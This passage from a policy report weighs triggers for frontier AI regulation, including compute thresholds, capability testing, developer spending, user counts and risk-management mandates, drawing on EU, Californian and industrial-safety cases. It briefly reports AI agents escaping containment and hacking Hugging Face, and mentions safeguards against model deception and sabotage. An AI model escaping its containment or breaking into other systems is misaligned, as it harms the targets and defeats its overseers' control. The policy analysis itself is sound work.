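The government has some reason to keep its tests secret. If it published them, developers could train their models on the answers, and the tests might reveal methods of attack. But developers need to know roughly where the threshold lies when they plan a model, and outsiders need to know whether officials apply it consistently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide who meets it, with no outside check. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such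 as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. The government could also describe the capability level publicly, as OpenAI does, and keep only the test tasks secret.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is not purely voluntary, which would make these weaknesses more serious. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it did not get approval for a broad launch until July. These cases also show how a vague trigger can come to impose heavy obligations. Officials made the decisions before the framework was finished, so they were judging individual models rather than applying a settled threshold.

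The NSA's tests cover only cyber capability. CAISI has separate voluntary agreements to test models before release, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says these also cover biological and chemical risks.

### Testing comes late

Defenders of compute thresholds object that test results come too late to prompt precautions during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties will probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. The American review may worsen this problem. Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible rather than early versions.

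Supporters of capability triggers can reply that testing need not wait until training ends. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and can test those. They can also extrapolate from earlier models, as METR did when it based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on what OpenAI privately expected its future models to do. With a safety margin, these methods could let developers start precautions before a model reached the dangerous level.

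The reply is convincing for established developers whose models improve fairly steadily. It is much weaker for a new company's first large training run, because there are no earlier models to extrapolate from and testing the first saved copies may reveal little. A rule requiring precautions from the first day of that run would still need a trigger such as planned compute.

### The incentive not to look

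Ball and Ramakrishnan's more serious objection is that the trigger would discourage testing. If a company takes on new duties only when it finds a dangerous capability, it has a reason not to look for one. They expect "quite perverse incentives" against investigating models and disclosing the results.

Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and either model could help someone make a pathogen. One company spends $2 million on thorough tests, discovers the danger and has to delay its release for months. The other runs a short test, finds nothing and releases its model the next day. The second company can do this without lying or refusing to test, by stopping early or choosing tasks that its model is likely to fail. If developers tested this way, the public would know less about the risks than it does now, because most of that knowledge comes from developers.

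Developers do test their models and publish unwelcome results, as OpenAI did with Astra, but the duties that followed were ones OpenAI had written for itself and could rewrite. Anthropic, by contrast, announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April 2026, and the government imposed the export controls in June. The announcement may not fully explain the controls, because the administration was also in a separate legal fight with Anthropic. Still, a competitor could reasonably conclude that it was safer to say less.

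Compulsory testing, with a minimum level of effort and an outside check on the results, would stop companies from avoiding their duties by staying ignorant of what their models can do. But the law must first say which companies have to test, and it can't use the test results to decide that. A few hundred evaluators can't test many thousands of models. Having the government run the tests doesn't solve the problem, since officials would still need a rule for choosing which models to test.

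A capability trigger therefore needs an earlier trigger based on something known without testing, such as training compute or the developer's spending. Heim and Koessler propose using compute to determine who must test and the test results to determine which safeguards a model needs. This removes much of the incentive to avoid testing, but it gives up part of the advantage of a capability trigger, because capable models that fall below the first threshold need not be tested. A threshold of 10^26 operations per model, for example, would miss a model like o1-mini.

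## The case for triggering on size: developer spending, revenue and user numbers

A regulator can learn how large a company or its user base is without testing any model, so size could serve as the first filter that a capability trigger needs. Supporters of entity-based and deployment-scale triggers think size is easier to observe than a model's internals and changes more slowly.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

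Ball and Ramakrishnan make the main case for an entity-based trigger. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Counting planned spending means the statute can cover a new company with a large budget before it finishes its first big training run. They offer the $1 billion threshold only as an illustration. In 2025, they counted five to ten American firms at the frontier.

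Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks and drug companies. American law mostly regulates drugs one product at a time, because a drug takes years to develop and little the company does after shipping a batch can make it more dangerous. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure anywhere in a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is closer to banking, since developers keep changing their models after release and must constantly monitor widely used systems for new attacks to keep them safe. The banking comparison works best for models that developers run on their own servers. An open-weight model is more like a drug that has shipped, because its developer can no longer change the copies people have downloaded.

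Some risks also involve the company as a whole rather than any one model. A foreign government could steal a training method and build powerful models of its own. An employee could sabotage the systems that monitor for danger. Other risks come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Together, the two could pose a serious risk that neither poses alone.

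A hard task can also be split among many small models. If a company trained 100 models with 5 × 10^24 operations each, every model would fall below both the European and the American compute thresholds, although the company had used 5 × 10^26 operations in total. A trigger based on total spending would not depend on how the company divided its compute among models.

However, most of these examples support company-wide duties more than a size trigger. The FRONTIER Act already applies to a developer as a whole once it has trained a single model above 10^26 operations, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this design as a sensible intermediate step. A law needs a size trigger mainly for companies that never train one very large model.

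Another advantage of company-wide duties is that the law doesn't have to define a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and extend their models, so if a law requires a safety report for each new model, someone must decide which updates count as new models. The European Commission tries to draw that line with its one-third rule for modified models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have developers report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in anything they are training, storing or running. Between those reports, developers would also report any major decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially.

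Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions. They warn that testing one component alone can mislead auditors about the overall risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among that paper's many co-authors, so it is not independent support for their view.

### Spending or revenue

Suppose a supermarket chain has $40 billion in annual sales and spends $20 million a year on small models that forecast demand. A laboratory has raised $5 billion from investors and spends $2 billion a year developing advanced models, but sells nothing. A trigger of $500 million in revenue would cover the supermarket and miss the laboratory. A trigger of $1 billion in AI spending would do the reverse, as a frontier AI law should. Adding a compute threshold to the revenue trigger, as California does, would exclude the supermarket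 but still miss the laboratory.

Revenue is easy to verify and gives some idea of whether a company can afford to comply. AI spending is harder to isolate, because company accounts often give a single total for research and development, and a large technology firm may have the same engineers working on search, advertising and a chatbot. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model with broad, human-level abilities, so companies could argue about what they were aiming for.

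The two authors mention the option of counting only what a developer spends on compute, which would be simpler. But a developer that owned its chips or got them cheaply from an investor might report less spending than a rival that rented the same chips at market prices, so the law would need a rule for valuing the chips.

A spending threshold can also go out of date. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $1 billion would pay for about 14 training runs of that size. A developer could therefore stay below the spending threshold while training a model that crossed every general compute threshold now in law. Cheaper chips would make this easier. If AI budgets keep growing, though, more companies will cross the $1 billion line. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the plausible forecast that a spending threshold will need much less frequent revision than a compute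 threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do.

A company might try to avoid the trigger by splitting its research among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to look through such arrangements. American labour law can treat closely linked companies as one employer, and banking regulators consider who controls a firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt to hide would be obvious. Firms in some other fields do stay below size limits to avoid regulation, but an AI developer that cut its research budget to do so would risk falling behind its rivals.

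### How Europe and China count users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms and search engines, reserves its heaviest duties for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The European Commission designates each of these services by name. Designated services must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children and elections. They must also pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data.

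The number of users is a reasonable proxy for harms that grow with the audience. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 10,000 each month, it could harm up to 100 people a month with a million users and up to 4,500 with 45 million. The number of users is a much worse proxy for the risk from biological weapons, because a single user could cause a catastrophe.

A high threshold also lets a regulator focus on a few services. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the DSA's heaviest duties applied to 22 platforms and two search engines in December 2025. The Commission spent €42.6 million that year on designation, supervision and related tasks, or about €1.8 million per service.

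The EU AI Act gives user numbers a smaller role. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model as a systemic risk, it considers the model's impact on the EU market, among other factors. The Act presumes this impact is high if the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Each of those businesses may build the model into products that reach many more people. Reaching 10,000 does not by itself place a model under the systemic-risk rules.

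China also uses numerical thresholds for online services. Its network data regulations, in force since January 2025, define a large platform partly by its having 50 million registered users or 10 million monthly users. In December 2025, its internet regulator proposed requiring a safety assessment for AI services that imitate human companions once they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. China's general 2023 rules on generative AI set no user threshold, but they apply only to services offered to the public.

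Counting users can be difficult. The DSA requires services to publish their average monthly users at least every six months, calculated over the previous six months, according to the Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023). Somebody who scrolls through search results without logging in or buying anything counts as a user, according to a summary of the guidance on JD Supra. Services should count each person only once where possible, and they may leave out bots. But the law does not require them to track individuals, according to Prighter's *Recital 77*, so a person who visits on a phone and a laptop without logging in may count twice.

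The Commission has the power to write detailed rules for counting users but had not used it by September 2025. That month, the law firm A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) pointed out that companies were choosing their own methods. The companies' published figures were therefore not always comparable.

### The Zalando and Amazon cases

Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, sells its own goods and hosts other sellers. Only the hosting makes it a platform under the DSA. The Commission counted everyone who used the site, more than 83 million people a month. Zalando claimed about 30 million, which it calculated from the value of the other sellers' sales.

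In September 2025, the EU's General Court ruled for the Commission. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen other sellers' products, so the Commission could treat all of them as having done so, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025). The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that when Zalando first sued, its chief executive complained to the Financial Times that the Commission judged his company on "visitors" and others on "users". Zalando has appealed to the Court of Justice, and the Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2026) lists the appeal on an agenda for March 2026.

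One figure was almost three times the other, and the two put Zalando on opposite sides of the threshold. User numbers can therefore depend on counting rules as much as training compute does, at least when a company combines several services in one product. The court's solution could also work for spending triggers. If a company couldn't separate its general-purpose AI research from its other AI work, the regulator could count all of it, which would give the company a reason to keep better records.

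Amazon accepted that its store had more than 45 million users but objected to using size as a proxy for risk. It argued that illegal and dangerous products are more common on small marketplaces, because large ones have a reputation to protect. The General Court answered in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) that even if Amazon's checks had worked so far, a store of that size could still expose a large part of the population to illegal products in future.

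Amazon also wanted the EU to use qualitative criteria instead of a single number. When the Commission drafted the law, it considered criteria based on a platform's social and economic effects, but rejected them because judging each case would take longer, cost more and leave companies less certain of their status. Amazon did not dispute the extra time and cost. It also pointed out that the threshold can miss a platform used by much of the population of a country such as Sweden, which has fewer than 11 million people. The court replied that such a platform is less likely to create EU-wide risks.

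Amazon's loss is only modest evidence that user numbers are a good trigger. The judges asked whether the legislature's choice was "manifestly inappropriate", a test that gives lawmakers wide discretion. They found the 45-million-user threshold lawful without having to decide whether it predicts harm better than the alternatives.

The Commission also uses these user numbers to help set its supervisory fees, which has led to more litigation. According to the General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the Commission estimated each service's users with data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. The court annulled the fee decisions for TikTok and Meta because the Commission should have set the counting method in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. According to SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission’s decisions setting supervisory fees*, the court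 kept the fees temporarily in effect and found no error in the companies' obligation to pay. In March 2026, MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reported new suits by Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and the pornography site Stripchat, partly over user metrics. A frontier AI law that used user numbers would do well to set the counting method before fees or other costly obligations depended on it.

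### What the designation of ChatGPT covers

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, according to Southern's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026). That is about 3.5 times the threshold, so a dispute like Zalando's over counting methods would probably have made no difference to the designation.

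It is harder to say which parts of ChatGPT the designation covers, because people often use the chatbot without searching the web. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering information retrieval but not conversation. Stan also notes that the platform label would have given OpenAI some protection from liability.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, find that the decision to designate ChatGPT does not appear to separate its functions. They compare it with the designation of Snapchat, which the Commission based on its social network rather than its messaging service. Even if the chat function has no designation of its own, they argue, it may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Whether the chat function is covered matters because a user can receive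 harmful advice in a conversation that involves no search.

Vermeulen and Lemoine also see the decision as proof that the DSA can cover services that didn't exist when it was drafted. They had argued in 2023 that ChatGPT could qualify as a search engine because it was about to gain access to the web. This flexibility depended on OpenAI adding search, and an equally popular chatbot without web access would not have fitted the same category. The process was also slow. The heavier duties will begin more than four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, although the search function arrived only partway through that period.

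### What size triggers miss

Each size trigger, used alone, would cover a different set of developers. The four companies below are hypothetical.

| Company | $1 billion a year in AI spending | $500 million in annual revenue | 45 million monthly users of its AI product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket chain with small forecasting models | No | Yes | No |
| Laboratory that spends $2 billion a year, sells nothing and uses its model only in-house | Yes | No | No |
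| Small start-up with a popular app built on another company's model | No | No | Yes |
| Small developer of an open-weight model that could help attackers | No | No | No |

User numbers don't reflect the risk from models that developers use only internally. If 3,000 employees use an unreleased model to write software and design its successor, the model has 3,000 users, regardless of its capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on financial markets. The model would have no customers, and the danger would depend partly on the company's other systems and staff. Brundage and colleagues warn that a model can cause harm even if the developer never uses it in a product for external users. User numbers are also available too late to trigger precautions during training.

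Supporters of user thresholds can answer that they are meant for harms that come from wide public use. A model used only inside a company will not give medical advice to millions of people or influence an election by talking to voters. This is a good defence of the DSA, which mostly lists risks to the public from online services. But a model's weights can be stolen, or its developer can lose control of it, before it has any public users, so regulators have reason not to rely on user numbers for those risks. A spending trigger can cover such a model because developing it costs money whether or not anyone outside the company uses it.

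User numbers are also hard to measure for open-weight models, because once people run a model on their own computers, its developer usually can't see how many are using it. Download figures are a poor substitute, since a hosting company may download a model once and serve a million customers, while a hobbyist may download ten versions and use none of them. The AI Act's presumption about registered business users has a similar weakness, because people can often download a model without registering with its developer.

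Regulators could partly solve this problem by counting users of the services built on the model. The company running a popular chatbot can report how many people use it, even if another company trained the model. This count would bring the start-up in the table under the rules, but not a criminal group running a private copy.

Spending triggers don't cover a small developer with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this perhaps the more concerning objection to their proposal, because dangerous abilities might eventually spread to models well behind the frontier. They reply that the largest developers would still create distinctive risks, such as new forms of deception by highly capable agents, and need separate rules. If only a manageable number of smaller firms had a particular dangerous capability, a second entity-based regime could cover them.

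The two authors admit that they have no "very good answer" for a world in which such capabilities are widespread. They recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure and warn that strict controls on possessing or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty. They are also cautiously open to a trigger that covers any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities. That trigger could cover the small developer but, unlike the spending trigger, it would require somebody to test the model first.

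## The case for requiring a risk-management system, and how such mandates have performed

Compute, capability and size triggers all require someone outside the company to set a threshold, while a management-system mandate leaves many of the more detailed thresholds to the company's own risk plan. Food processors, chemical plants and offshore oil platforms have operated under such mandates for decades, long enough for researchers and accident investigators to see some of the results.

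### Why let firms write their own rules

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and producing results. A design standard controls how the firm acts, a performance standard controls its results, and a management-system mandate controls its planning.

The best choice depends on how alike the firms are and how easily officials can measure the harm. If every dry cleaner uses the same kind of machine, the government can order them all to fit the same filter. If inspectors can measure the smoke from each chimney, they can set a limit and let factories decide how to meet it. Neither approach suits meat processing very well. A sausage factory and a chicken plant have different hazards, and American inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which could not detect bacteria. Coglianese and Lazer think a planning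 mandate makes most sense in such cases, because the firm knows its own operations far better than the government does.

A mandate can also make firms look for improvements they would otherwise miss. Suppose a study of a factory's solvent use costs $20,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a change worth $100,000 to the owner. The expected gain is only $10,000, so the owner won't pay for the study. If the law requires the study anyway, the owner will make any profitable change it reveals, which will also reduce the neighbours' exposure to solvent.

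A firm's owner has no financial reason to make a change that costs more than it saves. Regulators therefore have to decide whether to require only a written plan or to make firms carry it out as well. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, and a state-authorised planner must certify it, but the firm doesn't have to follow it. American food-safety rules require firms to write a safety plan and carry it out.

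Governments turn to risk-management mandates when they can't measure results well, so they will also have trouble telling a good plan from a bad one.

### Applying the theory to AI

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for management-system mandates for AI. They compare fixed rules to highway guardrails, which help only if somebody already knows where the road goes, and a management-system mandate to a dog's leash, which lets the dog explore while a person holds the other end. A fixed rule such as a ban on using race as a variable wouldn't prevent discrimination by software that relied on postcodes instead, and it might stop developers from checking for the problem.

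Under Coglianese and Crum's proposal, a developer would document what a system is for and how it could fail, put safeguards in place, test them and revise the plan. Regulators or outside auditors could review the work. They give the example of a self-driving test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to classify her correctly. They suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked for more testing at night. They would keep fixed rules for well-understood problems, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone who asks about self-harm.

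Much of their argument rests on the variety of AI uses, which range from film recommendations to cancer screening. A frontier AI law covers a few companies that use similar chips and training methods, so variety is a weaker argument for it. But Coglianese and Lazer also ask whether an industry's technology is stable over time, and frontier AI's plainly isn't. Officials also can't judge safety by counting catastrophes. The theory still favours a planning mandate for frontier developers, mainly because any method written into a statute would soon be obsolete.

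### The law must still say who needs a plan

A mandate to have a risk-management system still needs a trigger. The American process-safety rule for chemical plants applies to firms that hold more than a set quantity of listed substances. The hazard-analysis rule for meat covers every meat and poultry processor, so the product is the trigger. California uses training compute and revenue to decide who must have a full framework.

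Coglianese and Crum suggest asking whether a human doing an AI system's task would need regulation, and what the worst outcome could be. These questions work for a film recommender, whose worst mistake might drive some customers away from a streaming service. They work less well for a general-purpose model, because it has thousands of possible uses and the worst of them is always alarming. A legislator couldn't use them to separate a university's small language model from a leading company's model.

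A mandate reduces how much the statute has to specify. The law can require a covered developer to define the level of hacking ability at which it will add safeguards, and leave the level and the tests to the developer. If a new software tool doubles what a model can do, the developer can change its tests within a month. The initial trigger can also be cruder, because a developer with a harmless model can comply by writing a short plan that explains why the model is harmless.

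The same freedom lets a company raise its threshold because a rival is about to release a better model. Moving thresholds into company documents solves the problem of slow revision only if someone can object to the revisions.

### What California and Europe require

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards they apply, how they protect the model's weights and how they use outside assessors. They must update the framework at least once a year, according to the law firm Steptoe. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

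Large developers must also send the state regular assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to O'Melveny, another law firm. These assessments cover a danger that user numbers don't measure. Frontier developers of any size must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They may leave out trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security, but must describe what they removed and keep the full information for five years, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*.

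Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the law secures only "disclosure of intent", whereas catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. That is a little harsh, because California can penalise a developer for breaking its own published framework. But the law doesn't require an outside audit, so the state may never learn of a breach. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends the approach as a way to gather evidence while officials still know too little to write detailed rules. It also warns that California hasn't settled how detailed developers' frameworks should be.

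Developers can meet the EU AI Act's duties on systemic risk by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories write a safety and security framework and send it to the Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each covered model. Most leading developers signed, but Meta declined when the code appeared in July 2025.

The European code covers a company's internal organisation in more detail than California's law does. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. In a typical company, a board committee might oversee the risk of weapons misuse, the head of a model team might own it, a risk office might monitor that team, and internal auditors might check all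 of them. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. These rules make it harder for a company to publish a plan that nobody is responsible for carrying out, but they can't guarantee that a safety officer will win a dispute over a release date.

### The first year under SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its first public dispute came within weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune (2026) reported. The framework calls for safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with high cyber risk. Midas said the model had reached that level and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it had to use them only when high cyber risk was accompanied by long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone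 for long periods. It admitted that its wording was "ambiguous".

OpenAI had written the rule itself, and it offered its clarification in the safety report it released with the model. No penalty appears to have followed. Disputes like this one may also encourage companies to write commitments too vague to violate, which would let them avoid both embarrassment and penalties. The penalties are already small. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold.

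In a more serious event, OpenAI's agents escaped their containment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not think the hack met SB 53's threshold for reporting. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which a break-in at a software company will rarely cause directly. OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

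OpenAI then began rewriting its safety rules. Supporters of management-system mandates hope for this kind of quick correction, although the hack prompted it, not the law. The part of SB 53 that failed was a fixed definition, which only the legislature can change.

Companies also loosen their own rules. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in its Preparedness Framework and said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The next month, shortly before applying a stricter security standard to a new model, Anthropic narrowed that standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, Time magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate.

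Some of these changes may be sensible, since the companies wrote their first frameworks with little experience and a promise they can't keep offers little protection. But a company removing an inconvenient limit will publish a similar justification to one correcting a mistake. SB 53 lets the public read the justifications but doesn't require anyone to approve them.

Official evidence is still thin. California's emergency office and attorney general must publish yearly reports starting in January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The attorney general and a state senator have already introduced a bill to strengthen the rules and slow AI development, CBS News reported in *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

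### What happened in older industries

**Toxic chemicals.** The best-known statistical test is Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). Fourteen American states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals, most of them around 1990. Bennear compared changes in toxic releases at about 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without such laws. Releases fell by roughly 30% more at plants that had to plan, and those plants were also more likely to cut pollution at its source. However, Bennear found no clear difference in releases beyond about six years after a state adopted its law.

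Coglianese and Lazer's theory offers a likely explanation. Firms find and make the cheap improvements when they write their first plan, so they have fewer left to find later. Staff may also start copying the previous year's plan. The study is limited because plants estimated their own releases, and the states that passed these laws may have differed from other states in other ways. Still, a 30% reduction is large for laws that required firms to review their chemical use but, in Massachusetts at least, didn't require them to act on their conclusions.

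American hazard-analysis rules require a food processor to draw a flow chart of its production and find the steps at which it can control a hazard. For each step, it must set a limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, monitor the step, and record what it does when something goes wrong. Processors don't need advance approval of their plans, but inspectors can read the plans and records and take samples.

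When the Department of Agriculture introduced its planning rule for meat and poultry in the late 1990s, it also limited how often a plant's products could test positive for salmonella. The rate for broiler chickens fell from about 20% before the rule to around 10% by 2000. In December 2001, a federal appeals court held that the department could not shut down a plant merely for failing the salmonella limit. The planning rule stayed in force, but the broiler rate had climbed back to about 16% by 2005. The department then said it would watch plants with poor results more closely, and it later began naming them. By 2008 the rate was near 7%.

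Inspectors didn't choose these samples to represent the whole country, and other things changed over the decade. But the rate rose while every plant still had a plan, which suggests that planning alone didn't keep chickens clean. The rate seems to have fallen when plants expected consequences for their test results.

It is similarly unclear how much hazard analysis contributed to the benefits of the Food and Drug Administration's hazard-analysis rule for juice. Travis Minor and Matt Parrett (2017) credited the rule with preventing several hundred illnesses a year, far fewer than the 6,000 or more the agency had forecast. Coglianese and Crum cite the study as evidence for management-based regulation, but the rule also required processors to treat juice to reduce dangerous microbes 100,000-fold. That requirement is a performance standard, and it may account for much of the reduction in illness.

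The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted its process-safety rule for chemical plants in 1992, eight years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Covered firms must analyse what could go wrong in each process that involves a dangerous chemical, write operating procedures, certify them every year and audit their own compliance every three years. Researchers can't easily test the rule the way Bennear tested planning laws, because it applied across the country and major accidents are rare.

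Accident investigations give a partial answer. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The refinery was subject to the rule and had a process-safety programme. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) found that managers had received warnings of serious problems from internal studies and audits for years, and that the company had done too little about them. Everyone killed was in or near work trailers that BP had placed close to the equipment. In the decade before the explosion, OSHA carried out only nine planned comprehensive process-safety inspections in the industries it targeted, none at a refinery.

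The catastrophe at Texas City shows how a planning system can find a danger without removing it. The paperwork contained the warnings, but nobody outside the company was reading it closely enough to insist on action. A catastrophe at one plant doesn't prove that the rule failed elsewhere.

**Offshore oil.** Britain adopted its safety-case rules in 1992, after a 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. A safety case is a document in which the operator argues, with evidence, that it has found the major hazards and controls them. The regulator must accept the argument before the platform can operate, which is a stronger check than the American food and chemical rules provide.

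No platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha occurred in British waters in the 30 years after the rules took effect. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the rules worked. If such disasters happened at random once every 25 years on average, there would be about a 30% chance of going 30 years without one even if the rules did nothing. Frontier AI laws will be hard to evaluate for the same reason, since a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the safety frameworks had prevented one.

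Regulators can also accept a document that doesn't describe reality. Federal officials approved BP's 2009 plan for responding to oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico. The plan listed walruses among the local wildlife, although none live there, and named a scientist who had died in 2005 as an expert. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, congressional investigators found that three other oil companies' plans also mentioned walruses.

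The safety case for the British military's Nimrod patrol aircraft failed in a similar way. One of the planes caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the contractor had left open more than 40% of the hazards it identified. The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the analysis as paperwork.

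### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Governments often rely on private auditors because they have too few inspectors of their own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested how well this works in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India. The state already required certain polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer.

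The experiment covered 473 factories, about half of which kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the factories, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. Factories in the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations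 on average.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. It is still strong evidence against letting a company choose and pay its own auditor with nobody checking the result.

Frontier developers in the United States are about to start with roughly that arrangement. On 3 December 2026, the White House's AI task force and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed on dates for implementing an accord they signed in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those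 controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline, and the accord is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Its trigger is the company's own signature, so it doesn't cover developers that choose not to sign. A month before the companies set these dates, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Gujarat results make it a fair question.

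Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. They also propose standard contract terms to keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body to oversee auditors, like the one that oversees the financial auditors of American public companies. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

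Copying the Gujarat system exactly would be difficult. Engineers could check an audit by measuring a factory's chimney emissions again, but two competent teams may disagree in good faith about whether a model would deceive its developer. Few organisations can do this kind of assessment, which limits random assignment of auditors. A regulator could still collect fees from developers, choose among the qualified auditors and have a second team repeat part of each assessment.

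### When plans changed conduct

Planning mandates seem to have worked best when they uncovered improvements that firms were willing to make, as toxic-chemical planning did for at least its first few years, or when somebody outside the firm could measure a result and act on it, as with salmonella control. Plans became mere paperwork when a fix was expensive, the danger seemed remote and nobody independent tested the claims. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash similarly thought that such strategies could help environmental policy but would not be reliable enough to be its mainstay.

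Frontier AI has some of the favourable conditions. A developer already wants to keep rivals from stealing its weights and to stop its agents from hacking other companies, so a required study may turn up protections it will gladly adopt. It has much less reason to delay a profitable model over a small chance of harm to strangers, so its plan for that risk will depend on outside pressure.

Outsiders can put pressure on a company only if its framework contains something they can test. For example, if a company promises to add safeguards when a model completes half of a named set of hacking tasks, with a stated budget and tools, an auditor can repeat the test. If the promise instead depends on the model giving attackers "meaningful" help, the company decides when that has happened. A company could still revise a numerical threshold as its models changed, but everyone could see whether it had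 been raised or lowered.

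## Whether firms arrange themselves around numerical cut-offs

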